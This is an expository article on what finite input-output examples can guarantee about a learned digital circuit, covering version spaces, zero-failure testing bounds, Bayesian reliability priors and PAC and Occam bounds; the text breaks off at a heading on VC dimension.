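# Certifying a circuit learned from input-output examples: what finite samples can and cannot guarantee

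## Circuits, examples and four meanings of "correct"

Learning a circuit from examples means inferring a digital circuit from a finite list of inputs and their correct outputs, without a description of the function behind them. Engineers usually write that description first and build the circuit from it. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, used learning from examples to produce a whole processor and reported an accuracy above 99.99999999999%. But the examples nearly always cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so it is hard to justify claims about how the circuit behaves on the rest.

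The target is the function the circuit should compute. An input-output example is an input paired with the target's output on it. The learned circuit is the one inferred from the examples.

### Gates and truth tables

A Boolean function takes n input bits, each 0 or 1, and gives one output bit. Circuits compute such functions with gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. Arora and Barak (2007) define a circuit in *Complexity Theory* as a directed graph without cycles, so each gate reads only input bits and the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit with several output bits computes one Boolean function for each.

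A truth table lists a function's output on each of its 2^n possible inputs. Here is the table for the majority of three bits a, b and c, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1:

| Input (a, b, c in that order) | How many bits are 1 | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
| 001 | one | 0 |
| 010 | one | 0 |
| 011 | two | 1 |
| 100 | one | 0 |
| 101 | two | 1 |
| 110 | two | 1 |
| 111 | three | 1 |

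*Boolean Circuits*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, gives a recipe for turning any truth table into a circuit. The recipe uses one AND gate for each row whose output is 1, wired to output 1 on that row alone (for row 011, its inputs are NOT a, b and c). An OR gate then combines the outputs of all the AND gates. For three-input majority, the recipe uses four AND gates and one OR gate. Because it works for every truth table, we can't rule out an odd pattern of outputs by claiming that no circuit produces it.

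A learner has a truth table with most of its rows blank. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) calls any way of filling in the blanks a completion. Circuit designers have long called blank rows "don't-cares", and their software fills them in whatever way makes the circuit small, which is harmless when the outputs on those rows do not matter. *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Lau Neto and colleagues, 2020) points out that in learning, the circuit must also be right on the blank rows.

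### Circuits with memory

Processors also contain registers, which are groups of memory cells that take new values at each tick of a clock. As the University of Porto's *Scan design techniques* explains, a circuit with memory can give different outputs for the same input, depending on its stored bits. For example, a toggle has one input bit and one stored bit. Input 1 flips the stored bit and input 0 leaves it alone, so repeated inputs of 1 give 1 and 0 alternately.

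We can avoid this problem by counting the stored bit as a second input and its next value as an output. The toggle then has an ordinary four-row truth table, that of XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. Cheng, Jin and colleagues treat their processor this way, with 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits that cover data, instructions and registers. A successor paper, *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), defines a simple processor as a function from a stored state and an instruction to the next state. Running a program applies that function repeatedly, each time to the state left by the previous step.

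Stored bits make the table larger. With N inputs and K stored bits there are 2^(N+K) combinations to test, and Auburn University's *Design for Test* adds that some stored states are hard to reach from outside. Chip makers reach them by linking the memory cells into a chain. In Auburn's four-bit counter example, the tester shifts 1000 into the chain, applies an input, pulses the clock once and shifts out the new state, which should be 0110. Without such access, part of each example stays hidden, and the examples no longer describe a Boolean function.

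### Black boxes, reference designs and the choice of inputs

A black box is a target that people can run but cannot read, such as a finished chip. A reference design is a readable description of the target, such as a netlist (a list of gates and their connections) or a formal specification. With a reference design, people can join the learned circuit and the reference into a single test circuit, called a miter, and have a SAT solver prove that the two never disagree. Cheng, Jin and colleagues note that formal methods can guarantee 100% accuracy but need a formal specification. Their own method starts only from examples.

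Some cases fall in between. In logic locking, a designer adds secret key bits to a circuit so that it works only with the right key. An attacker may have the netlist and an unlocked chip, but not the key. The chip is a black box, but the attacker knows that the target is one of 2^k functions for a k-bit key.

Examples also differ in who picked the inputs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios assume inputs drawn independently and uniformly at random. Rai and colleagues used similar sampling in a 2020 contest. Ten teams received 12,800 random examples of each of 100 functions and had to submit small circuits, which the organizers scored on 6,400 held-out examples per function. Some of the functions added two 256-bit numbers, so the examples covered only a tiny fraction of a truth table with 2^512 rows.

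Alternatively, the learner can choose each input, which makes the example a probe. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) presents a benchmark in which a language model probes a hidden circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and each answer contains the output of every gate. A sensible start is the all-zero input, followed by each input with a single 1. For n input bits, these n+1 probes are enough when the circuit has no deep chains of gates, but deeper circuits may need more. With about 10^12 candidate circuits and eight bits in each answer, singling out one circuit takes at least five probes, because each answer can divide the candidates into at most 256 groups.

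Inputs can be chosen to test exactly where two candidate circuits differ, but the share of failures among them cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because it depends on who picked them. Random inputs allow that estimate but cannot be aimed at the differences.

### Four claims about a learned circuit

People who call a learned circuit C correct, for a target f, may mean any of four things:

1. Agreement on the examples: C gives the recorded output on every example seen.
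2. Low error rate: for an input X drawn from a stated distribution, the probability that C(X) ≠ f(X) is at most ε.
3. Low error rate with confidence 1−δ: a procedure announced the bound ε after looking at a random sample, and the chance of drawing a sample on which that procedure announces a false bound is at most δ.
4. Agreement on every input: C(x) = f(x) for all 2^n inputs x.

The claims get harder to establish as the list goes on. A circuit can have a low error rate without anyone knowing it. A stated confidence gives grounds for believing that the error rate is low, but it describes the procedure, not the circuit. If many people each drew a fresh sample and followed the same procedure, at most a fraction δ of them, on average, would announce something false. Agreement on every input means that the error rate is zero under every distribution, with no allowance for errors or for a chance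 that the claim is false.

Suppose the target is majority and the examples are the first six rows of its truth table, from 000 to 101. A learner returns the two-gate circuit c AND (a OR b), which agrees with all six examples. It also happens to be right on 111, but on 110 it outputs 0 where majority is 1.

The circuit is wrong on input 110, so it does not agree with the target on every input. Under the uniform distribution its error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%, which is high by hardware standards. The rate depends on the distribution, ranging from 0% if 110 never occurs in use to 100% if it is the only input that does. A claim such as "at most 1% error, with 99% confidence" has no basis here, because the six rows are the first six in counting order and were not drawn at random. Drawing six different rows at random would not justify the claim either. Of the 28 ways to pick six rows out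 of eight, seven leave out 110, so this faulty circuit would pass such a test a quarter of the time.

### What the examples leave open

Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, uses "version space" for the set of candidates that agree with every observation so far, and measures progress by counting them. If any Boolean function of n bits can be a candidate, there are 2^(2^n) to start with, because a truth table has 2^n rows and each can hold 0 or 1. N distinct examples fix N rows and leave the others free, so 2^(2^n − N) functions remain, however careful the learner is.

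On any input outside the examples, exactly half of the functions in the version space output 1 and the other half output 0, however many examples there are. Flipping a function's output on that one input gives another function that still fits every example, so the functions form pairs in which one outputs 1 on that input and the other outputs 0.

For n=3 there are 2^8 = 256 functions, and N=6 examples leave 2^2 = 4. With the six majority rows, all four have a natural description:

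| Function that fits all six examples | Output on 110 | Output on 111 | Errors of c AND (a OR b) on these two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| c AND (a OR b) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c AND (a XOR b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two of the bits are 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a table of this size and show that the pattern in the last column is general. Whatever function a learner chooses, it gets both unseen inputs right for one possible target, one of them right for two targets, and neither right for the remaining target. A cleverer learner can change which targets these are, but not how many fall into each group.

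More data does not narrow down the function much until the truth table is nearly full. The table for a function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 rows. A million distinct examples cover more than 95% of them, but 2^48,576 functions still fit those examples. The learned processor has 1,798 input bits, so the number of rows in its table has 542 digits.

Treating an even split between remaining functions that output 1 and those that output 0 as a 50% chance of being wrong assumes that all these functions are equally likely. Thornton makes this assumption, and so gets a probability of 1/k that a function picked from k remaining functions is the right one. The assumption seems fair for secret keys, since a sensible designer picks them at random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified equal weights for learning in general, and that using them amounts to assuming a world in which the past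 carries no information about unseen cases. They still accept the weaker claim that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some target on which it does badly and another learner does well.

Certification requires only that weaker statement. Learned circuits often do well on unseen inputs, because real targets have structure and good learners favour it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes this as alignment between the learner and the targets that actually occur. But the examples do not show whether a particular learner and target are aligned.

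The usual way to choose among circuits that fit the examples is to prefer simple ones, but this can select a faulty circuit. In the majority example, the faulty circuit has the fewest AND and OR gates of the four, fewer than majority needs. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a more extreme case. The first 16 outputs are all 0, so the simplest function that fits them is probably 0 everywhere, and it then fails on every test input. The paper uses this case to argue for picking training inputs at random.

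### Three premises that can close the gap

Unless we test all 2^n inputs, a guarantee about unseen inputs must rely on something besides the examples. There are three main candidates.

Random sampling is the least demanding assumption. It removes no extra functions from the version space, but it makes large errors hard to miss. If the inputs on which a circuit fails carry 10% of the probability, a few dozen random tests will almost certainly hit one. Confidence bounds for one fixed circuit tested on fresh inputs need only this assumption. It can support a claim, with stated confidence, that the error rate is low on the distribution sampled. The accuracy claim for the learned processor also depends on it.

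The next option is to restrict which functions the target may be. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) holds that learning with guarantees always requires some assumption of this sort about what generates the data. A limit on circuit size is a natural choice, and it shrinks the class drastically. By the counting argument in the Waterloo notes, each gate in a circuit with n inputs and m gates can be one of two types and has fewer than 2^(2(m+n)) possible sets of inputs. So there are fewer than 2^24,100 circuits with 20 inputs and 100 gates, compared with 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 inputs.

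Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, show how a limit on circuit size also limits prediction errors. Their predictor goes through the truth table in order and always predicts from the smallest circuit that fits the outputs so far. Leaving aside ties between equally small circuits, each error forces that circuit to grow by at least one gate. If the target has a circuit of g gates, the predictor therefore makes at most g errors over the whole table. The bound does not show where in the table those errors fall.

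PAC bounds, which cover circuits chosen to fit the examples, rely on both a restricted class of circuits and random sampling. Arguments that finite tests establish correctness on every input, or that chosen probes eliminate every rival candidate, also need a restricted class, but not random sampling. Even a small class can still require a long test. A single AND gate on 20 inputs, some of them negated, outputs 1 on only one of about a million input combinations, and a tester who never tries that combination cannot tell the gate from a constant 0.

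Equivalence checking can prove that a circuit agrees with a reference design on every input, without relying on examples. The proof doesn't need a distribution, a δ or an assumption that the target is simple. However, someone must already have written the reference, and the proof shows that the circuit is correct only if the reference is.

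## Testing one fixed circuit on fresh random inputs

When there is no reference design to check against, random testing gives the simplest guarantee about unseen inputs. After the learner finishes the circuit, a tester draws new inputs from the stated distribution, runs both the circuit and the target on them, and compares the outputs. A test fails if any output bit is wrong.

### What a clean run shows

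Suppose the circuit has error rate ε. It passes one random test with probability 1−ε, and N independent tests with probability (1−ε)^N. Since 1−ε is never larger than e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−εN). The tester wants it to be no larger than δ, so it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 300 random tests 4.9% of the time, and worse circuits pass less often. So if a tester announces "at most 1% error" only when a circuit passes all 300 tests, the probability of a false announcement is below 5% for any circuit.

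After N tests with no errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate at confidence 1−δ is 1−δ^(1/N). At 95% confidence this is very close to 3/N, because ln 20 is 2.996, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The tester can keep extending an error-free run and quote the latest bound without lowering the confidence level. The bound falls as N grows, so the tester can only quote a false bound if the circuit passes every test up to the first N at which the bound is false, and the probability of that is at most δ.

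*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant with a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands. By the formula, showing that the system meets this target with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests with no failures. The table shows how the number of tests needed grows for smaller error rates.

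| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9999% | Time for 95% at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3.0 × 10^3 | 4.6 × 10^3 | 1.4 × 10^4 | 3 milliseconds |
| 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 1.4 × 10^6 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10^-7 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^8 | 30 seconds |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 50 minutes |
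| 10^-11 | 3.0 × 10^11 | 4.6 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 3.5 days |
| 10^-13 | 3.0 × 10^13 | 4.6 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 347 days |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of tests by less than five, while each extra nine of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies it by ten.

Neither the number of gates nor the number of input bits appears in the formula. A circuit of ten gates and one of ten million need the same number of tests, because the argument treats each test as a biased coin flip and never looks inside the circuit. (Circuit size starts to matter when the learner used the same examples to build the circuit.)

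For a black box, the formula is nearly optimal. Consider a perfect circuit and one whose error rate is just above ε, where the tester doesn't know which inputs the faulty circuit gets wrong. If the faulty circuit passes all N tests, its results are identical to the perfect circuit's, so any rule that certifies the perfect circuit also certifies the faulty one. To keep the chance of this at or below δ, the tester needs at least ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1−ε)) tests. For ε = 10^-3 and δ = 5%, that is 2,995 tests, against 2,996 from the simple formula. Reliably estimating an error rate below about 1/N requires extra knowledge, such as where failures are likely to be.

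The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a circuit that passed is good. If a workshop makes only circuits with a 1% error rate, slightly worse than its customers will accept, about one in twenty will pass 300 tests, and all of those will be bad. The share of bad circuits among those that pass depends on the error rates of the circuits the workshop makes.

### When some tests fail

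The tests still give an upper bound on the error rate if the circuit fails a few of them. If it fails k of N tests, with N chosen in advance, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is δ. With no failures, this is the earlier bound. At 95% confidence and for large N, the bound is about 4.7/N after one failure, 6.3/N after two and 10.5/N after five.

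The method can also give a lower limit if δ is split equally between the two ends. One failure in 10,000 tests puts the error rate between 0.00025% and 0.056% at 95% confidence. The range is wide, but the interval's real confidence never falls below the stated figure.

Many machine-learning papers instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder tool. It guarantees that the observed error rate in N tests falls more than a margin γ below the true rate with probability at most e^(−2Nγ²). Reducing this bound to δ takes ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) tests, so halving the margin quadruples the number of tests.

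In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this bound to validate readable stand-ins for neural networks that classify sequences of numbers. Each stand-in is a register automaton, a small state machine that can store a few of the numbers it reads and compare later ones with them. In each validation round, they drew 600 fresh sequences and accepted the automaton if it disagreed with the network on at most 30. By Hoeffding's inequality, passing this test gives 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 90% of inputs. The Clopper-Pearson method would put the minimum agreement at about 93.3% with 30 disagreements and 99.5% with none.

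Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests here because it has to hold for error rates near one half, where results vary most. Results vary far less when failures are rare, but the inequality does not account for that. Using it to certify an error rate of 10^-13 would require a margin that small, which takes about 1.5 × 10^26 tests, compared with 3 × 10^13 for the zero-failure bound.

Hong and colleagues also use the zero-failure bound to test whether the automaton's answers are stable under small changes to the input. On each sampled sequence where the automaton and network agree, a checker looks for a small change that flips the automaton's answer. If it finds none in 600 samples, such fragile sequences make up at most about 0.5% of inputs, again with 95% confidence. Together, the two results imply that the automaton both agrees with the network and is stable on at least about 89.5%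 of inputs, but with 90% confidence, because the two 5% failure probabilities add. Hong and colleagues call an accepted automaton "PAC-validated" on the sampled distribution and state that this is not exact equivalence.

### What the bound assumes

These bounds apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled. They also require independent tests, fresh data, a fixed circuit and a correct oracle (the source of the expected answers). Any of these conditions can fail in practice.

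Tests can easily fail to be independent when a tester checks a processor by running programs on it. A loop that repeats a million times may contain only a handful of distinct inputs, so a million passes give little more evidence than a handful. Salako and Zhao model this with the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first outcome, so the system passes any number of tests with probability 1−x. If x is 1 in 10,000, the system then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or a trillion.

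Test inputs are no longer fresh once they have influenced the circuit. In the extreme case, the learned circuit stores the answers to all 10,000 test inputs and outputs 0 on everything else. It gets a perfect test score but may be wrong on almost all other inputs.

A fixed circuit is one that stays the same throughout testing. Stored bits can change a circuit's behavior between tests, as in the toggle from the previous section, unless the tester sets them afresh for every test along with the other inputs. Choosing among many circuits by their test results also breaks the assumption of a fixed circuit. If 20 candidates each have a 1% error rate and each gets its own 300 tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes every test. A tester who chooses that candidate and quotes the bound for a single circuit overstates the confidence.

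If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the tester sees only half the true error rate, and doubling the bound corrects for that. But if the circuit and the oracle share a mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same misreading of a manual, no number of tests will reveal it. With a black-box target, false failures are more likely than missed ones. The target's output is right by definition, but the equipment that records it can occasionally flip a bit, and even a very rare recording error will show up in 10^13 tests.

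### Test, repair, retest

When a circuit fails a test, learners usually look at the inputs on which it failed, repair the circuit, and test again until a version passes.

Suppose a circuit with 64 input bits is wrong on 5% of inputs. It fails about 15 of 300 random tests. For each failed input, the learner adds a few gates that correct the output on that input alone, much as the truth-table recipe adds one AND gate per row. The repaired circuit passes all 300 tests, and applying the rule of three to this result would put its error rate below 1%. But the repair changed the output on only about 15 of the 2^64 possible inputs, so the true error rate is still almost exactly 5%. The probability that the repaired circuit would pass 300 fresh random tests is about 2 in ten million.

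The reused tests became weaker evidence because the learner saw which inputs failed. Reuse does much less harm if the tester reports only "failed". The learner's tenth version is then the same for every test set on which the first nine versions failed, so one test set can serve every round, provided the tester divides δ among the rounds. Few learners can work that way, though, since they usually need a failing input to find the fault.

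Drawing fresh inputs for each round solves the leak, but each round still gives a bad circuit another chance to pass by luck. If every round allows δ = 5%, a learner whose repairs never help can have up to a 5% chance of passing each time. Over 20 rounds, its chance of passing at least once can reach 64%. Because the loop ends only on a pass, any circuit with an error rate below 100% will eventually be certified if enough rounds are allowed.

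The remedy is to draw fresh inputs in every round and use a smaller failure probability each time:

δ_i = δ/(i(i+1)) in round i.

Round i gets δ_i = δ/(i(i+1)), so the first three rounds get δ/2, δ/6 and δ/12. Because 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), the first r terms add up to δ(1 − 1/(r+1)), which is below δ for every r. The version tested in round i is fixed before the round starts and the new sample is independent of it, so the chance that this version has an error rate above ε and still passes is at most δ_i. Summed over all rounds, the chance of ever certifying such a version is at most δ. This bound assumes nothing about the repairs, which may even add new faults.

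This protection adds relatively few tests, because the number needed in round i, ln(i(i+1)/δ)/ε, grows only logarithmically with i. For an error rate of one in a million and δ = 5%, a single test campaign needs 3.0 million clean tests. In the loop, round 1 needs 3.7 million, round 10 needs 7.7 million and round 100 needs 12.2 million. The learner can keep the old tests to catch relapses, but they no longer count towards N.

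Hong and colleagues instead cap the number of rounds at B and give each round an equal share of δ, δ/B. For ten rounds with their settings, this adds 461 samples to each round's 600. An equal split works well when a project can set the cap in advance and keep to it, but the shrinking sequence is safer when the project has no fixed end.

### Failure rates near 10^-9 per hour

Civil aviation requires critical systems to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

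Direct testing cannot practically establish very low failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than allowed would require running them three times as long without a failure.

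Their conversion to failures per input is useful for circuits. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so keeping its probability of failure over that time below 10^-9 requires an error rate per input below 2.8 × 10^-15. They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them fast. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing would take 16 days. A learned circuit without memory can also be tested very fast, but this is no advantage if it runs equally fast in use, since at a billion inputs per second an error rate of 10^-13 means a failure about every three hours.

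Debugging makes a program more reliable, but reaching the aviation target this way could take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time using data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth stage of repair. Extending the trend, they estimated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

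This happens because frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longest to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They add that most such models assume every repair works, though a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount.

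Another proposal is to have three teams write separate versions and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in 10^12. However, in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. Circuits learned from the same examples would face the same objection, since gaps in the examples could make them all fail on the same inputs.

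Looking back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on how many tests someone can run, and that cheaper computers have moved it. Readers had often taken the limit to be fixed, for example at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. As the number of tests grows, the two researchers argue, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle become the main obstacle. This seems right for circuits too. A thousand machines could run the tests in the last row of the table above in about eight hours, but the result would still depend on the recorded answers being correct.

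### Prior belief and its price

The bounds so far use only the test results. A Bayesian assessor also uses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the error rate before testing, and updates it as results come in. The updated distribution gives the probability that this particular circuit is good, which a confidence level does not provide.

Littlewood and Strigini show that, under a prior expressing near-total ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a one-half chance of surviving another t hours. We must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours before we can give even odds of a billion more. Evidence from a much shorter test helps little. If the requirement is a median of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the assessor must essentially have believed before the test that the system would meet the requirement.

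A different kind of prior does much better. A circuit, unlike a mechanical part, may simply have no faults, and an assessor can give that possibility a probability of its own. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n demands as

p + (1−p)(1−q)^n,

where p is the probability that the system is fault-free and q is its failure probability per demand if it is not. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays put. If p is 0.99, the system has at least a 99% chance of never failing over its whole life. The rule of three can't deliver anything like that, because even a bound of 3/N allows for several failures once the number of uses is well above N.

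Clean tests strengthen the case, and we can bound their effect without knowing q. If p = 0.9, then after a clean run of any length, the chance of surviving an equally long run is at least 97.4% even for the worst value of q, compared with 50% under ignorance. For a run ten times as long, it is at least 92.7%. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works. An aircraft type makes perhaps a thousand test flights but may make 10^8 or 10^9 flights in its lifetime. The tests justify only the first six months with a small fleet, those months justify the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. The scheme relies on the record staying clean, since a single failure reduces the probability of a fault-free system to zero.

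Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below 10^-3". The assessor then reports the least favourable result among all priors that fit those beliefs.

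*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how many more tests this caution can require. In one example, the software must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough. A conservative assessor who keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates needs 46,861. The difference of about 42,000 tests comes from the detailed shape of the prior, which probably nobody had evidence for. After one failure and an attempted repair, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Both totals count the failure and give the repair no credit, which is stricter than starting again from zero.

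*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that raises an alarm when a self-driving car is in danger. The monitor fails once, after a clean run has built up 95% conservative confidence in it. If the log shows whether this was a false alarm or a missed danger, confidence can drop to zero, and no later clean run restores it. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor would practically never fail in that particular way, so the failure rules out a good monitor. The assessor can prevent this only by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure. If the log records only "failure", confidence recovers after a finite number of tests. Discarding the failure type is therefore not conservative, because it makes the monitor look better.

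Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can also greatly reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao gave assessors a 5% prior belief that successive test results were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, conservative confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. If the tests are independent, even a circuit with a small error rate is unlikely to pass a very long run of them. A bad circuit is quite likely to pass if the tests all repeat the same easy case, so a long enough clean run makes a bad circuit with correlated tests the more probable explanation. Some prior belief in a fault-free circuit keeps confidence from falling to zero, because such a circuit also passes every test. If the prior puts 90% on a fault-free circuit and 5% on a bad circuit hidden by perfectly correlated tests, confidence levels off at about 95%, and more tests of the same kind can't raise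 it.

The main objection is that the conclusion depends largely on the prior. According to the 2025 paper, its partial priors strongly influence the result at very high reliability. The objection applies even more to the 99% floor for a fault-free system, which just restates the prior. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems built to a given standard would ever fail, or counting the systems in service that have never failed, though they accept that both approaches have weaknesses.

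For a learned circuit, the obvious source of a prior is the learning method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which, starting from ignorance, the probability of success after n successes in n attempts is (n+1)/(n+2). If success means a circuit with no faults at all, a method needs eight perfect circuits in a row to justify a prior of 90%, and 98 in a row for 99%. Confirming that those circuits were perfect would take an exhaustive test or a proof against a reference design. The new target would also have to resemble the old ones, which is hard to argue when nobody can read it.

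## Guarantees from the training examples: PAC bounds for circuits

Certifying a circuit from its training examples would avoid the extra examples that a fresh test requires. The zero-failure bound does not allow this, because the learner picked the circuit for fitting those examples. If a million candidate circuits are each wrong on 1% of inputs, about 49,000 on average will fit all of 300 random examples.

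PAC bounds deal with this by requiring so many examples that probably no bad circuit in the whole class fits them all.

### Valiant's definition

Leslie Valiant introduced this way of analysing learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": δ measures the "probably" and ε the "approximately". In the form now standard, an algorithm PAC-learns a class H of Boolean functions if it meets one condition for every target f in H, every distribution D over the inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given N independent inputs from D, each with f's output, it must return a circuit h such that

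Pr[error rate of h under D ≤ ε] ≥ 1−δ.

The probability is over the draw of the N examples. N may depend on ε, δ and H, but not on f or D, so the learner needs no knowledge of the distribution. But the error rate must be measured on the same distribution that supplied the examples. Learning is efficient if the running time grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of input bits and the size of the target's circuit.

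### The union bound

For a finite class, a short proof gives a sufficient N. Call a circuit in H bad if its error rate exceeds ε. As in a fresh test, one particular bad circuit fits N random examples with probability at most (1−ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). There are at most |H| bad circuits, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This last fact is the union bound. The probability that any bad circuit fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εN), and that is no larger than δ when

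N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

So with probability at least 1−δ, every circuit in H that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε. This holds however the learner chooses among them. If H contains only one circuit, ln|H| is 0 and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound.

The proof never uses the assumption that the target belongs to H. That assumption only ensures that some circuit in H fits the examples. If the learner finds one, the guarantee holds for any target, as long as the learner fixed H before seeing the examples.

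### Counting circuits

To use the formula we need the number of functions in the class. A gate with two inputs can compute any of 16 functions, because its truth table has four rows. Each of its two wires comes from one of the n input bits or one of the s gates. That makes at most 16(n+s)² choices per gate, and for circuits of s gates whose last gate gives the output,

|H| ≤ (16(n+s)²)^s.

Some of these descriptions are useless, such as gates wired in a loop, but counting too many only makes the bound more cautious.

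For n = 64 inputs and s = 1,000 gates, ln|H| is at most 1,000 × (ln 16 + 2 ln 1,064), or about 16,712. With ε = 10^-3 and δ = 10^-6, ln(1/δ) adds only 13.8, so the learner needs about 16.7 million examples, less than one row in a trillion of the truth table. The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Gates (64 inputs, ε = 10^-3, δ = 10^-6) | Training examples needed | Fresh tests needed for one finished circuit |
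|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128,000 | 13,816 |
| 100 | 1.3 million | 13,816 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 million | 13,816 |
| 10,000 | 212 million | 13,816 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 billion | 13,816 |

The size of the class accounts for nearly all of the examples required. Reducing δ from 10^-6 to 10^-12 adds about 14,000 examples, while doubling the number of gates more than doubles the total. Renumbering the gates changes the description but not the function, so the formula counts each function a huge number of times. Correcting for this reduces the total from 16.7 million examples to about 10.8 million.

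### Occam bounds

Nobody knows in advance how many gates an unknown target needs, so a fixed size limit is awkward. Occam bounds, which go back to *Occam's Razor* (1987) by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, avoid it. The learner fixes a binary code for circuits in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A circuit whose codeword has L bits gets a share δ·2^(−L) of the failure probability. In any such code the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ and the union bound works as before. With probability at least 1−δ, every circuit that fits all N examples has an error rate of at most

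(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N,

where L is that circuit's own code length. The learner can therefore train first and read off L afterwards.

The bound is useful when the circuit takes far fewer bits to describe than the answers it reproduces. In the example above, a 1,000-gate circuit takes about 24,000 bits, roughly 1/700 of the 16.7 million output bits in the training set. A circuit that stores N arbitrary answers needs about N bits, so the formula allows an error rate of up to 69%, which is worse than guessing.

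The bound works because there are few short codewords, so it is unlikely that any bad circuit with a short codeword fits the examples by luck. It does not assume that simple circuits are more often right, an assumption that failed in the majority example. The bound holds for any code the learner chooses before seeing the examples. An engineer who expects an arithmetic circuit can give adders and multipliers short codewords, which tightens the bound if the target turns out to be an adder and loosens it only slightly otherwise.

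### VC dimension and the fewest examples that can suffice

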